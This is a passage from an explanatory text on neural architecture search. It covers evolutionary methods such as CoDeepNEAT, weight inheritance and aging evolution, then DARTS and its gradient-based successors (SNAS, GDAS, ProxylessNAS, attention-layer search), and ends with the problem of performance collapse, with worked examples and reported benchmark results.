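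Miikkulainen and colleagues adapted NEAT to deep networks by making each node gene represent a whole layer, including its type and size. Connections no longer carry evolved weights, but innovation numbers and species work as before. The resulting networks were often complicated and irregular, so the researchers added a second version, CoDeepNEAT, which evolves two populations side by side. One contains modules, which are small groups of layers, and the other contains blueprints that specify how to arrange modules into a network. A module's fitness is the average fitness of all the networks that used it.

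On CIFAR-10, CoDeepNEAT ran for 72 generations, assembling 100 networks in each generation and training each network for eight epochs. After full training, the best network had a test error of 7.3%, compared with 6.4% for a network whose settings an earlier automatic method had tuned. But it learned much faster, reaching 20% error in 12 epochs, while the other took more than 30. This is probably because the search scored networks after only eight epochs, which favours those that learn quickly.

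### Should children inherit trained weights?

Training every child network from random weights discards what its parent learned. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) let children keep the weights of every layer whose shape the mutation left unchanged. This is Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of acquired traits, which a program can use even though living things do not evolve that way.

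The population held 1,000 networks, shared among 250 computers. Each computer repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, and mutated a copy of the other. It then trained this child network for about 28 epochs and added it to the population. Mutations could insert or remove a convolution, add a skip connection, change the learning rate or reset the weights. One mutation changed nothing, so the child trained for longer. Every search began with networks that had a single layer and no convolutions.

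Five such searches on CIFAR-10 reached an average test accuracy of 94.1%. A single run without weight inheritance reached 92.2% in the same time, and one with random selection reached 87.3%. The best network reached 94.6%, compared with 96.7% for the best human design of the time, but the search had started from almost nothing.

Prellberg and Kramer (2018), in *Lamarckian Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested inheritance more carefully, repeating each experiment 20 times. Their search keeps one parent at a time and replaces it when a mutated child scores higher. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes follows a worse child for five steps. With inheritance and four epochs of training per child, the search found networks that averaged 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 once fully trained, after using 128 training epochs in total. Without inheritance, the search reached 82.3% after 512 epochs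 with four epochs per child, and 84.8% with 16 epochs per child.

Inheritance also made short training less biased against large networks. The search with inheritance and the search that trained for 16 epochs both settled on about seven blocks of layers, while the four-epoch search without inheritance settled on about six. On two easier datasets, the gains were marginal. Part of the gain on CIFAR-10 may come from the inherited weights rather than better structures, because the saved networks probably carried their weights into the final training.

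Inheriting weights also makes architectures harder to compare, because a child's score depends on both its own structure and all the training its ancestors received. A good structure with few ancestors can lose to a mediocre one with many, and a child can inherit weights that happened to turn out well. This mattered less for the 2017 search, which aimed to produce a single fully trained network, than it would for a search for an architecture that other people will train from scratch.

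### Aging evolution

In their 2018 search, Real and colleagues dropped inheritance and crossover and changed the rule for discarding candidates. They call the method aging evolution, or regularized evolution. It searches the NASNet cell space, using the two mutations that re-route an input or swap an operation, and works as follows:

1. Build 100 networks with random cells. Train each for 25 epochs on CIFAR-10 and record its accuracy on 5,000 validation images.
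2. Draw 25 networks at random from the 100 in the population.
3. Take the most accurate of the 25 as the parent.
4. Copy its architecture and apply one mutation. In 5% of cases, leave the copy unchanged.
5. Train the child from random weights, score it and add it to the population.
6. Remove the oldest network in the population, whatever its score.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the search has trained 20,000 networks, then choose the best from the full record, including those removed.

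Each search ran on 450 GPUs for about seven days, which is 75,600 GPU-hours in total, or about 3.8 per network. At that rate, each GPU can train only about 44 networks in a week, one after another, so a typical line of descent is at most a few dozen mutations long. Lines of networks that train faster can fit in more generations, and Real and colleagues suspect that this favours networks that need less compute, even though the score ignores speed.

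The draw of 25 sets how strongly the search favours its best candidates. The program draws with replacement, so the best network in the population appears in the sample with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 0.22$$

With a population of 100 networks and a sample of 25, the best network becomes the parent in about 22% of cycles and the second-best in about 17%. In 93% of cycles the parent comes from the top ten. If the sample were a single network, every parent would be chosen at random, while with a much larger sample, most children would come from one or two networks. Real and colleagues tried five combinations of population and sample size, and this one worked best.

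The program removes the oldest network, even though it may be the best, because scores are noisy. Training the same architecture twice gives different accuracies, which typically vary by about one percentage point in these small, briefly trained networks. Suppose an architecture with a true accuracy of 90% scores 92%, and nothing else in the population scores above 91%. If the program always removed the worst network in the sample, as older methods did, this one would stay until another network scored higher. It would be the parent in 22% of cycles, so in 5,000 cycles it would have about 1,100 children because of one lucky training run.

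Under aging evolution, the same network lasts for 100 cycles and has about 22 children, each trained from scratch and given a new score. Roughly one of the 22 is an exact copy, which will probably score close to 90%, and most of the others will be no better. After the lucky network is gone, its descendants have to compete on their own scores. An architecture can stay in the population for long only if it scores well each time it is retrained.

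The rule can also remove a good architecture whose children happen to score badly. That architecture stays in the full record and can still be the final choice, but the search stops building on it. The best recorded score is likely to be a lucky one, so Real and colleagues took the best 20 networks from each search, enlarged them and trained them for 600 epochs before comparing them.

Real and colleagues tested their explanation on a toy problem in which noise is the only difficulty. Each candidate is a string of zeros and ones, and its score is the fraction of zeros plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a string of 100 digits, changing one digit moves the true score by 0.01, which is as large as the noise, and in longer strings each change is even harder to detect. Both removal rules did about equally well on short strings, and removing the oldest candidate did better as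 the strings got longer. Real and colleagues also compared the rules on real networks in five small-scale settings, and removing the oldest gave significantly higher accuracy in all but one, a greyscale version of ImageNet where the runs were extremely short. The results support the rule more firmly than the explanation, which Real and colleagues present as a conjecture.

### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search

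Zoph and colleagues had already searched the NASNet space with a reinforcement learning controller, so Real and colleagues could compare evolution with that controller directly. They ran aging evolution, the controller and random search five times each, with 20,000 networks per run and the same code for building and training them. For tuning, they tried the five combinations above for evolution and eight learning rates for the controller, whose other settings earlier work had tuned. The results exclude the tuning runs.

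Evolution found accurate networks sooner than reinforcement learning, reaching half of the maximum accuracy in roughly half the time. By the end, the two were about equally accurate, and both were ahead of random search. After the networks were enlarged, the evolved ones needed less computation than those found by reinforcement learning for similar accuracy, and were more accurate than those found by random search for similar computation. In smaller experiments on five combinations of dataset and search space, evolution was ahead in all five after 5,000 networks and equal or better at the end.

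In Real and colleagues' comparison, evolution's advantage was mostly speed and simplicity. It has few settings to tune and needs no controller, a second neural network that proposes candidates. The comparison covers only one family of search spaces, and Real and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the controller and that a very long random search might catch up. According to the textbook chapter, random search can come within half a percentage point of more sophisticated methods, which is a reason to be cautious about evolution's lead over it.

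On average, the evolved cells concatenated three standard deviations more intermediate results in their output than random cells did. Real and colleagues then trained networks that differed in this respect and confirmed that accuracy rose with the number of results concatenated, which gave people a design rule they could use directly.

The best evolved architecture, AmoebaNet-A, had an error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10 with 3.2 million weights, against 3.41% with 3.3 million for the best cell from the controller, though the two may not have been trained identically. On ImageNet, a version with 87 million weights reached 82.8% accuracy, about the same as other searched networks of that size and above the 81.5% of the best human design in the comparison. Enlarged to 469 million weights, the same architecture reached 83.9%, a record in 2018 that was partly due to its size.

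A cheaper variant, AmoebaNet-D, combined evolutionary search with manual design. Real and colleagues identified which mutations were still improving the networks late in a search, applied more of them by hand, and adjusted the result for training speed. AmoebaNet-D won a Stanford competition for training an ImageNet classifier to a set accuracy at the lowest cost. Its training cost $49.30, 16% less than that of the runner-up, a ResNet.

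### A small search in 2026

Aging evolution is still in use, sometimes on problems small enough for an ordinary computer. Kömürcü and Petkevičius (2026) used it in *Evolutionary Architecture Search for Chlorophyll-a Prediction in Lakes using Sentinel-2* to design a classifier that detects algal blooms in lakes from satellite measurements. The dataset has 1,151 observations from Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, each with 14 numerical features. They put all the observations from each lake in either the training or the test data, so that a network could not score well by memorising individual lakes.

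The population held 64 candidates. In each round, the program picked the best candidates from random samples of ten, bred 20 children from them, changed one to three settings in each child, and removed the oldest candidates. It scored each candidate by averaging 15 training runs (three random starts on each of five splits of the training data), which reduced the noise before selection. The search tried 2,720 candidates in about five hours on 20 processor cores, or roughly two core-minutes per candidate.

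Kömürcü and Petkevičius selected networks by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bloom a higher score than a randomly chosen non-bloom. The best hand-designed network had 10,625 weights and an AUC of 0.790 on the test lakes. A searched network with 433 weights reached 0.820, and two with 409 weights reached 0.818 and 0.819. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 74.8%. All the best candidates had a single narrow hidden layer, so the search mostly showed that the hand-designed networks were too large for 801 training examples.

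The reduction in size is the most convincing part of the result, because it is so large and the smaller networks were not clearly worse. The gain in accuracy is much less certain. Kömürcü and Petkevičius give a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points for accuracy on the 350 test examples, larger than the 1.5-point gain. By a rough calculation, the standard error of each AUC is also about 0.024, although the difference between networks is somewhat less uncertain because they were tested on the same examples. The small variation they report between training runs does not include the uncertainty from which lakes were in the test set.

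The gain can't be credited to architecture alone, because the search also chose the update rule, the learning rate schedule and whether to average the weights over training, while the hand-designed networks kept their original update rule and schedule. Kömürcü and Petkevičius tried random search in preliminary work but report no comparison with it, so the study provides no evidence that evolution was needed to find these networks. The study used only one dataset with one split, but it shows that a search taking a few hours can be worth running on a small problem.

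## How can the choice of structure be learned by gradient descent?

An evolutionary search gets only a validation score from each network it trains, and that score doesn't show which part of the network to change, or how. Gradient descent provides this information for weights, because a slight change in a weight changes the loss slightly. It can't do so for a choice between a convolution and a pooling layer, because there is nothing halfway between them. *DARTS*, by Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang, makes the choice continuous by running all the candidate operations at once and learning how much of each to use.

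### Mixing the operations

In the graph of a DARTS cell, each node is an array of numbers, and each of the four intermediate nodes adds up what arrives along its arrows:

$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

In a finished network, $o^{(i,j)}$ is a single operation. During the search, DARTS replaces it with a weighted average of all the candidates:

$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o^{(i,j)})}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)})}\; o(x)$$

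The numbers $\alpha$ are the architecture parameters. The fraction in front of $o(x)$, called a softmax, turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. Each of the two types of cell has 14 arrows with eight candidates per arrow, which gives 224 architecture parameters in total. The whole construction is a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate.

Suppose an arrow has three candidates and all three architecture parameters are zero, so each candidate has a share of 1/3. For one entry of the array, the candidates output 1, 2 and 6, and the mixture is 3. Suppose the loss falls by 1 for each unit this entry rises. The gradient for each architecture parameter is the candidate's share times the amount by which its output falls short of the mixture, which gives 2/3, 1/3 and −1. Gradient descent raises the third candidate's parameter and lowers the other two.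 In a real search, the program adds up these contributions over every entry, every image in the batch and every copy of the cell. DARTS starts with all the architecture parameters at zero so that every operation gets an equal share of the early training.

### One optimisation inside another

The search uses half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to train the weights and the other half, the validation set, to train the architecture parameters $\alpha$. This is the usual nested problem of architecture search, except that the search is over continuous numbers instead of a list of structures. The outer loop minimises $L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha)$, where $w^*(\alpha)$ is the set of weights with the lowest training loss for that $\alpha$.

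Training the weights and the architecture parameters on separate images matters a good deal. When Liu and colleagues trained both together on all the images, the best cell had a test error of 3.56%. When they alternated between the two, still on all the images, the error was 4.16%, worse than random search. With separate images, it was 2.76%. They attribute the difference to the architecture parameters overfitting the training data when the images are not split.

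Problems of this form are called bilevel. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, compare them to an interaction in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Here the leader chooses $\alpha$, knowing that the follower will choose the weights that minimise the training loss. If the follower has several equally good responses, the problem is not fully defined until one specifies which response the follower chooses. A large network usually has many sets of weights with the same training loss, so in practice the response is the set of weights that training happens to reach.

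Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the supernet to the end after every small change in $\alpha$. DARTS approximates the trained weights by taking just one training step of size $s$ from the current weights:

$$w^*(\alpha) \approx w' = w - s\,\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$$

A change in $\alpha$ now affects the validation loss in two ways. It changes the mixture directly, and it changes $w'$, because the training step depends on the mixture too. The chain rule gives a term for each:

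$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}(w', \alpha) \;-\; s\,\nabla^2_{\alpha,w} L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)\,\nabla_{w'} L_{\text{val}}(w', \alpha)$$

The term on the right accounts for how the weights respond. It contains a table of second derivatives with one entry for each pair of an architecture parameter and a weight. For a supernet with a million weights, that is 224 million entries. But the formula needs only the product of this table with one vector, the validation gradient. This product is the rate at which $\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{train}}$ changes as the weights move in the direction of that vector, so the program can estimate it by moving the weights slightly both ways:

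$$\nabla^2_{\alpha,w} L_{\text{train}}\,\nabla_{w'} L_{\text{val}} \approx \frac{\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{train}}(w^+, \alpha) - \nabla_\alpha L_{\text{train}}(w^-, \alpha)}{2\epsilon}, \qquad w^{\pm} = w \pm \epsilon\,\nabla_{w'} L_{\text{val}}(w', \alpha)$$

Liu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 divided by the length of the validation gradient. One round of the search then goes as follows:

1. Take a trial training step from $w$ to $w'$ on a batch of training images.
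2. At $w'$, compute the gradients of the validation loss with respect to both $\alpha$ and the weights.
3. Move the original weights by $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ along the validation gradient, and compute the $\alpha$-gradient of the training loss at each position.
4. Combine the results and update $\alpha$.
5. Go back to the original weights and take an ordinary training step with the new $\alpha$.

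This version is called second-order DARTS. The first-order version sets $s$ to zero, which drops the right-hand term and treats the current weights as if they were already the best response. By a rough count, a second-order round takes five forward and backward passes through the supernet and a first-order round takes two. That fits the published search times of 4 and 1.5 GPU-days.

### A problem small enough to solve by hand

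Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with one architecture parameter $a$ and one weight $w$:

$$L_{\text{val}} = aw - 2a + 1, \qquad L_{\text{train}} = w^2 - 2aw + a^2 = (w-a)^2$$

The best weight for any $a$ is $w = a$. Substituting this into the validation loss gives $a^2 - 2a + 1 = (a-1)^2$, so the right answer is $a = w = 1$, with a validation loss of zero.

The first-order method holds $w$ fixed, so its gradient for $a$ is $w - 2$, which is zero only when $w = 2$. Training meanwhile moves $w$ towards $a$, so the process settles at $a = w = 2$, where the validation loss is $4 - 4 + 1 = 1$.

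With a trial step, the gradient is $w' - 2 + 2sa$. The last part is the response term, since the second derivative of the training loss is −2 and the validation gradient for the weight is $a$. When the process settles, $w' = w = a$, so $a - 2 + 2sa = 0$ and

$$a = \frac{2}{1+2s}$$

| Trial step size $s$ | Where $a$ settles | Validation loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first-order) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
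| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

In the *DARTS* example that starts at $a = 2$ and $w = -2$, the first-order gradient has the wrong sign. It is −4, so the first update raises $a$, away from the minimum at $a = 1$. With $s = 0.5$, the trial step moves $w$ to $w' = 2$ and the gradient is +2, which is exactly the slope of $(a-1)^2$ at $a = 2$.

*iDARTS* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2021) explains why 0.5 works. The exact gradient contains the inverse of the second derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights, and the single trial step replaces that inverse with $s$. In the toy problem the second derivative is 2, so its inverse is 0.5. A real network has millions of weights, so its second derivatives form a matrix, and no single step size can replace that matrix's inverse. *iDARTS* improves the estimate by adding further terms of a series. In the toy problem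 with $s = 0.1$, the series is $0.1 + 0.08 + 0.064 + \dots$, which approaches 0.5.

Liu and colleagues set $s$ equal to the learning rate for the weights, a simple choice that worked. That rate starts at 0.025 and falls to zero over the search, so the response term fades, and by the end second-order DARTS is nearly the same as first-order DARTS.

### Turning the mixture back into a network

At the end of the search, each arrow still carries a mixture. DARTS defines the strength of an arrow as the largest share of any operation on it other than zero, the operation that stands for no connection. For each intermediate node it keeps the two strongest arrows, and on each of these it keeps only the operation with the largest share. Here is an invented example for the intermediate node that has three arrows coming in, with four candidate operations:

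| Arrow from | Zero | 3×3 convolution | Max pooling | Identity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.40 | **0.30** | 0.20 | 0.10 | keep the convolution |
| Input 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | **0.20** | 0.10 | drop the arrow |
| Node 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.26** | 0.24 | keep the pooling |

Zero has the largest share on all three arrows, yet the node keeps two of them. Liu and colleagues excluded zero partly so that every node would have exactly two inputs, as in the cells they were comparing against. They also considered its share uninformative, because increasing it only shrinks the node's values, which batch normalisation then rescales.

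A cell in the supernet runs 98 operations, not counting zero, and the final cell keeps eight of them. Some of the choices are close, like the one between pooling and identity in the example, and the search never runs the resulting network on its own. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the search four times, discarded the weights, trained each cell from scratch for 100 epochs, and picked the one with the best validation accuracy. They then built a larger network from that cell and trained it for 600 epochs.

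### Results in 2018

The table gives the main results from *DARTS* on CIFAR-10 and on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The text results are measured in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each position, so lower is better. The CIFAR-10 results all use cutout, a form of data augmentation that blanks out a random square of each training image. ENAS is an earlier method in which a reinforcement learning controller picks parts of a supernet.

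| Method | CIFAR-10 error | GPU-days | Penn Treebank perplexity | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, second-order | 2.76 ± 0.09% | 4 | 55.7 | 1 |
| DARTS, first-order | 3.00 ± 0.14% | 1.5 | 57.6 | 0.5 |
| Random search | 3.29 ± 0.15% | 4 | 59.4 | 2 |
| ENAS | 2.91% | 4 | 58.6 | 0.5 |
| NASNet-A (reinforcement learning) | 2.65% | 2,000 | – | – |
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution) | 2.55 ± 0.05% | 3,150 | – | – |

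The main achievement of DARTS was to come within about 0.2 percentage points of the evolved cell with roughly a thousandth of the computing. Its reported search times leave out one GPU-day for choosing among the four cells, as well as the final training, which took 1.5 GPU-days on CIFAR-10 and three on Penn Treebank. Including these, the whole process took about a week on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues also retrained the NASNet-A cell with their own code and got a test error of 2.83%, so the DARTS cell matched it under equal conditions.

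The gain in accuracy over simpler methods is less impressive. The random search trained 24 random cells for 100 epochs each, kept the best, and came within 0.53 percentage points of DARTS. Liu and colleagues concluded that the design of the search space matters a lot. The ± figures come from training the chosen cell ten times, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if the whole search were repeated.

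The cells also transferred unevenly to other datasets. On ImageNet, with a limit of 600 million multiply-add operations per image, the CIFAR-10 cell had an error of 26.7%. NASNet-A had 26.0%, the best evolved cell 24.3%, and ShuffleNet, a hand-designed network, 26.3%. On Penn Treebank, the recurrent cell beat a carefully tuned standard recurrent network, which had a perplexity of 58.3. On WikiText-2, a larger text collection, the same cell did worse than a tuned standard network, with a perplexity of 69.6 against 66.0.

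### Why sample one operation?

A supernet runs every candidate operation at once, and training has to store each operation's output to compute gradients. With $N$ candidates per arrow, it therefore needs roughly $N$ times the memory and computing of an ordinary network (Cai, Zhu and Han, 2018, *ProxylessNAS*). This is why DARTS searched on small images with a network of only eight cells and enlarged the result afterwards. When Liu and colleagues searched with 20 cells, they had to cut the initial number of channels from 16 to 6 to fit the supernet on one graphics processor, and the resulting cell was slightly worse, with an error of 2.88%.

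There is also a gap between the mixture and the network that replaces it. *SNAS* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) traces part of this gap to the order of averaging. DARTS averages the operations' outputs before passing them to the next layer, whereas the search is meant to find a network that performs well with one operation on each arrow. Because layers are not linear, the mixture's output can differ from the average output of those single-operation networks. For example, suppose two operations with equal shares output 3 and −3, and the next step sets negative values to zero. The mixture passes on 0, while networks with just one of the operations pass on 3 or 0, an average of 1.5.

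Xie and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10. The DARTS supernet had a validation accuracy of 87.67% at the end of the search, which fell to 54.66% when only the selected operations were kept, without retraining. DARTS also deletes six of the 14 arrows, which probably accounts for some of the fall. A low score before retraining does not prove that the selected cell is poor, because DARTS trains it again from scratch. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that the best mixture and the best single choice need not agree.

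### Keeping random choices differentiable

A program can treat the shares as probabilities and draw one operation per arrow instead of averaging. But gradients can't pass through a random draw. The REINFORCE rule that Zoph and Le used avoids this problem but needs many samples, whereas the methods below use the gradient of the loss itself.

Most of them rely on a trick that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, turned into a general tool. To draw option $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, a program draws a random number $u_k$ between 0 and 1 for each option, computes $g_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$, adds $\log \pi_k$, and picks the option with the largest total. All the randomness is now in the $g_k$, which do not depend on the probabilities. The only step without a useful gradient is picking the largest, and a softmax can approximate that:

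$$y_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the result is to a single choice. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. The totals are −1.17, −0.53 and −1.24, so the draw picks option 2. The softened version gives:

| Temperature | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
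|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.327 | 0.348 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.262 | 0.495 | 0.243 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.001 |

At low temperatures the softened sample is almost the same as a real choice, but its gradients vary widely from draw to draw. At high temperatures the gradients are steadier, but the sample is closer to an even mixture of the options. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and gradually lower it. Researchers are still working on this tradeoff, and *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) proposes estimators with less variance.

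### SNAS, GDAS and ProxylessNAS

Xie and colleagues used the softened samples directly in their method, SNAS, and lowered the temperature towards zero during the search, so that the supernet was nearly a single network by the end. The supernet had a validation accuracy of 88.54% during the search, and the selected cell had 90.67% without retraining. They also trained the architecture parameters and the weights on the same images, and SNAS reached an error of 2.85%, compared with 3.56% for DARTS when trained this way. They suggest that the separate validation data in DARTS partly made up for the bias of the mixture.

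SNAS narrows the gap, but it uses as much memory and time as DARTS because its softened samples still contain a little of every operation, according to *Efficient Neural Architecture Search for End-to-end Speech Recognition via Straight-Through Gradients* (2020). Setting the temperature to zero would leave only one operation to run, but *DSNAS* (2020) points out that the search gradient in SNAS is not valid at zero, because its formula divides by the temperature.

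Dong and Yang (2019), in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*, solve this with a method called GDAS. It makes a hard choice in the forward pass, so only one operation per arrow runs, but in the backward pass it computes gradients as if the choice had been the softened one. In the example at temperature 1, raising the parameter of option 2 would raise its softened value of 0.495 at a rate of 0.25, while raising the parameters of options 1 and 3 would lower that value at rates of 0.13 and 0.12. If more of option 2 would reduce the loss, one update raises its parameter and lowers the other two, although options 1 and 3 never ran. The gradient is biased because the forward and backward passes no longer match.

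With eight candidates, this cut the memory and time per step to about an eighth. GDAS needed more steps, 240 epochs compared with 50 for DARTS, but a search still took about four hours on one graphics processor, or seven on an older model. It found a cell with an error of 2.82% on CIFAR-10 and only 2.5 million weights. Dong and Yang had designed the reduction cell by hand and searched only for the normal cell. When they searched for both, the error was 2.93%. The lower memory use should have allowed a search directly on ImageNet, but their attempts performed poorly, and they suggest that the settings needed more tuning.

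Cai and colleagues did get a direct search on ImageNet to work. Their method, ProxylessNAS, draws one operation for each position according to the shares $p$ and represents the draw with gates $g$, which are 1 for the chosen operation and 0 for the rest. For the gradient, it treats the gates as if they were the shares:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_i} \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial g_j}\, p_j(\delta_{ij} - p_i)$$

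where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The difficulty is that $\partial L/\partial g_j$ requires the output of operation $j$, even if its gate is closed, so the formula would bring back the memory problem. Cai and colleagues therefore draw two operations for each update and ignore the others. Suppose the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the program draws options 1 and 3. Their shares of the pair are 0.714 and 0.286. If the update changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, the program rescales them to 0.525 and 0.175, and option 2 stays at 0.3. The reasoning is that the best operation should also win when compared with any other one alone.

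The saving let Cai and colleagues drop the repeated cell, so each block could be different. It also let them include speed in the search. The time an operation takes on a phone has no gradient with respect to $\alpha$, but the expected time does, because it is the sum of the operations' times, each weighted by its share. They predicted these times with a model fitted to measurements of 4,000 networks on a Google Pixel 1, and added the expected total to the loss.

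The ImageNet search took 200 GPU-hours. The gradient-based version found a network with 74.2% accuracy that took 79 milliseconds per image on the phone. MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network for phones, had 72.0% accuracy at 75 milliseconds. Without the speed term, nothing in the search favored fast operations, and the resulting network took 158 milliseconds. After Cai and colleagues narrowed it to 83 milliseconds, its accuracy was only 71.8%. They also trained the same gates with REINFORCE instead of the gradient estimate, which gave a slightly better network, with 74.6% accuracy at 78 milliseconds. So most of the reduction in search compute seems to come from sharing weights and running one operation at a time, rather than from the gradient estimate.

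Yao, Xu and colleagues (2019) search without random draws in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Proximal Iterations*. They keep a continuous number between 0 and 1 for every operation, but on each arrow run only the operation with the largest number. They compute the gradient for that single network, use it to update the numbers, and choose again. This made the search more than ten times faster than second-order DARTS.

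### Choosing attention layers in language models

In 2026, researchers are using the same techniques to decide which layers of a language model can do without full attention. Full attention compares every position in a text with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Two alternatives need less computation. One uses only a window of recent positions, and the other, linear attention, compresses the past into a summary of fixed size. *DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer of a 36-layer model a softmax mixture of full, windowed and linear attention. It lowers the temperature during the search and keeps the type with the largest share, as in DARTS. The loss combines the difference from the original model's predictions with the expected amount of computation for attention.

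Chen and colleagues freeze all the weights during the search, so there is no inner training problem and no response term. As a result, the search takes only 12.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, while an earlier search for the same kind of model used 200 billion tokens. Preparing the linear attention layers takes another 100 million tokens and training the final model 600 million, so the search is the smallest part of the work. With a budget equivalent to nine layers of full attention, the model scored 87.6 on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts. The best earlier method for choosing layers scored 86.3, although that figure comes from another team's experiments.

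A search with frozen weights cannot account for how well the layers would adapt to one another after a change. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes FlashMorph2, which trains the weights and one score per layer together. For each draw, it adds Gumbel noise to the scores, assigns full attention to a fixed number of layers with the highest totals, and runs exactly that network, so errors build up through the layers as they would in use. *AutoCompress* (2026) shrinks language models using softened Gumbel samples, which it gradually sharpens into single choices. It replaces the rough formula for resource use with running times measured for each layer on the system that will serve the model.

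## Why does gradient-based search often choose poor networks, and what repairs it?

As a DARTS search runs, it tends to fill its cells with skip connections (the identity operation). The supernet's validation loss keeps falling, but the cell extracted from the supernet gets worse. Researchers call this performance collapse.

In *Fair DARTS*, Chu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS four times on CIFAR-10 and tracked the eight leading operations in the cell. After about 20 epochs, skip connections made up a growing share of the eight, reaching as many as five. In a search directly on ImageNet, skip connections were selected for 11 of the 19 layers. Because these layers only pass values on, the final network was shallow and reached just 66.4% accuracy.

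DARTS can start choosing worse networks without any rise in validation loss. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, trained every network in a space of only 81 to find out which was best. DARTS came close to the best network, but from about epoch 40 its choices got worse, while the supernet's validation error levelled off and never rose. Ordinary early stopping, which ends training when the validation loss rises, would therefore have let the search continue.

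### Sharp curvature

Zela and colleagues also tested DARTS on four spaces that keep its skeleton but offer fewer operations per arrow:

- **S1** has two operations on each arrow, preselected by repeatedly dropping the least important ones.
- **S2** has a 3×3 separable convolution and a skip connection.
- **S3** adds the zero operation to S2.
- **S4** has a 3×3 separable convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise.

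DARTS filled its cells mostly with skip connections in S1, S2 and S3, even though these spaces are parts of the original one and should have been easier to search. In S4 it chose noise for five of the eight operations in the normal cell, although noise can only harm a finished network.

Their explanation starts with the final rounding step, which replaces each mixture with a single operation. This moves the architecture parameters from the point the search reached to a nearby one. If the validation loss curves sharply around the point the search reached, even a short move raises the loss substantially. Near a minimum, a move of length $d$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\lambda d^2/2$. With $d = 1$, the rise is 0.05 for a curvature of 0.1 and 0.25 for a curvature of 0.5.

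Zela and colleagues measured the curvature by computing the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the validation loss with respect to every pair of architecture parameters, on a random batch of images. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. During standard searches, this eigenvalue rose along with the test error of the extracted cells, and across 24 architectures from S1 the two had a correlation of 0.867. Supernets with low curvature never lost much accuracy when they were rounded.

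This led to a stopping rule. The program averages the largest eigenvalue over five epochs and divides the average from five epochs earlier by the current one. If this ratio is below 0.75, the search stops and returns the earlier architecture. For example, a rise from 0.30 to 0.42 gives a ratio of 0.71 and ends the search. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the rule cut the mean test error from 4.66% to 3.05% in S1 and from 6.95% to 4.17% in S4. It helped in all 12 combinations of the four spaces with three small image datasets.

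Zela and colleagues also tried to keep the search away from sharply curved regions by training the supernet's weights, in the inner loop, with heavier data augmentation or a larger weight penalty (a loss term proportional to the sum of the squared weights). Both changes lowered the curvature and the test error. The version they recommend, RobustDARTS, picks the best of four searches as DARTS does, but uses a different strength of augmentation or penalty in each. In the original search space, it did no better than DARTS on CIFAR-10 (2.95% error against 2.91%), the dataset on which Liu and colleagues had developed DARTS, but it cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.58% to 18.01%.

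High curvature is a useful warning sign, but it does not seem to be what makes a network bad. *DARTS-* (Chu et al., 2020), a follow-up to *Fair DARTS*, found good networks in searches where the largest eigenvalue rose almost steadily to a high value. In S3, for instance, a collapsed DARTS search ended with an eigenvalue of 0.52 and a network with 94.84% accuracy, while the *DARTS-* search ended with 0.42 and 97.58%. The stopping rule could have rejected the better network. Some evidence still supports the idea that rounding is risky in a sharp region, because the *DARTS-* supernet lost accuracy more gradually than the DARTS supernet when Chu's team shifted the architecture parameters in random directions.

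### What an architecture parameter measures

DARTS keeps the operation with the largest share of the mixture, assuming that a large share means a large contribution. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption by fixing one arrow of a trained supernet to a single operation, training the rest until it converged again, and measuring the supernet's validation accuracy. In S2, the skip connection had the larger architecture parameter on 12 of the 14 arrows, but the supernet was more accurate with the convolution on half of them.

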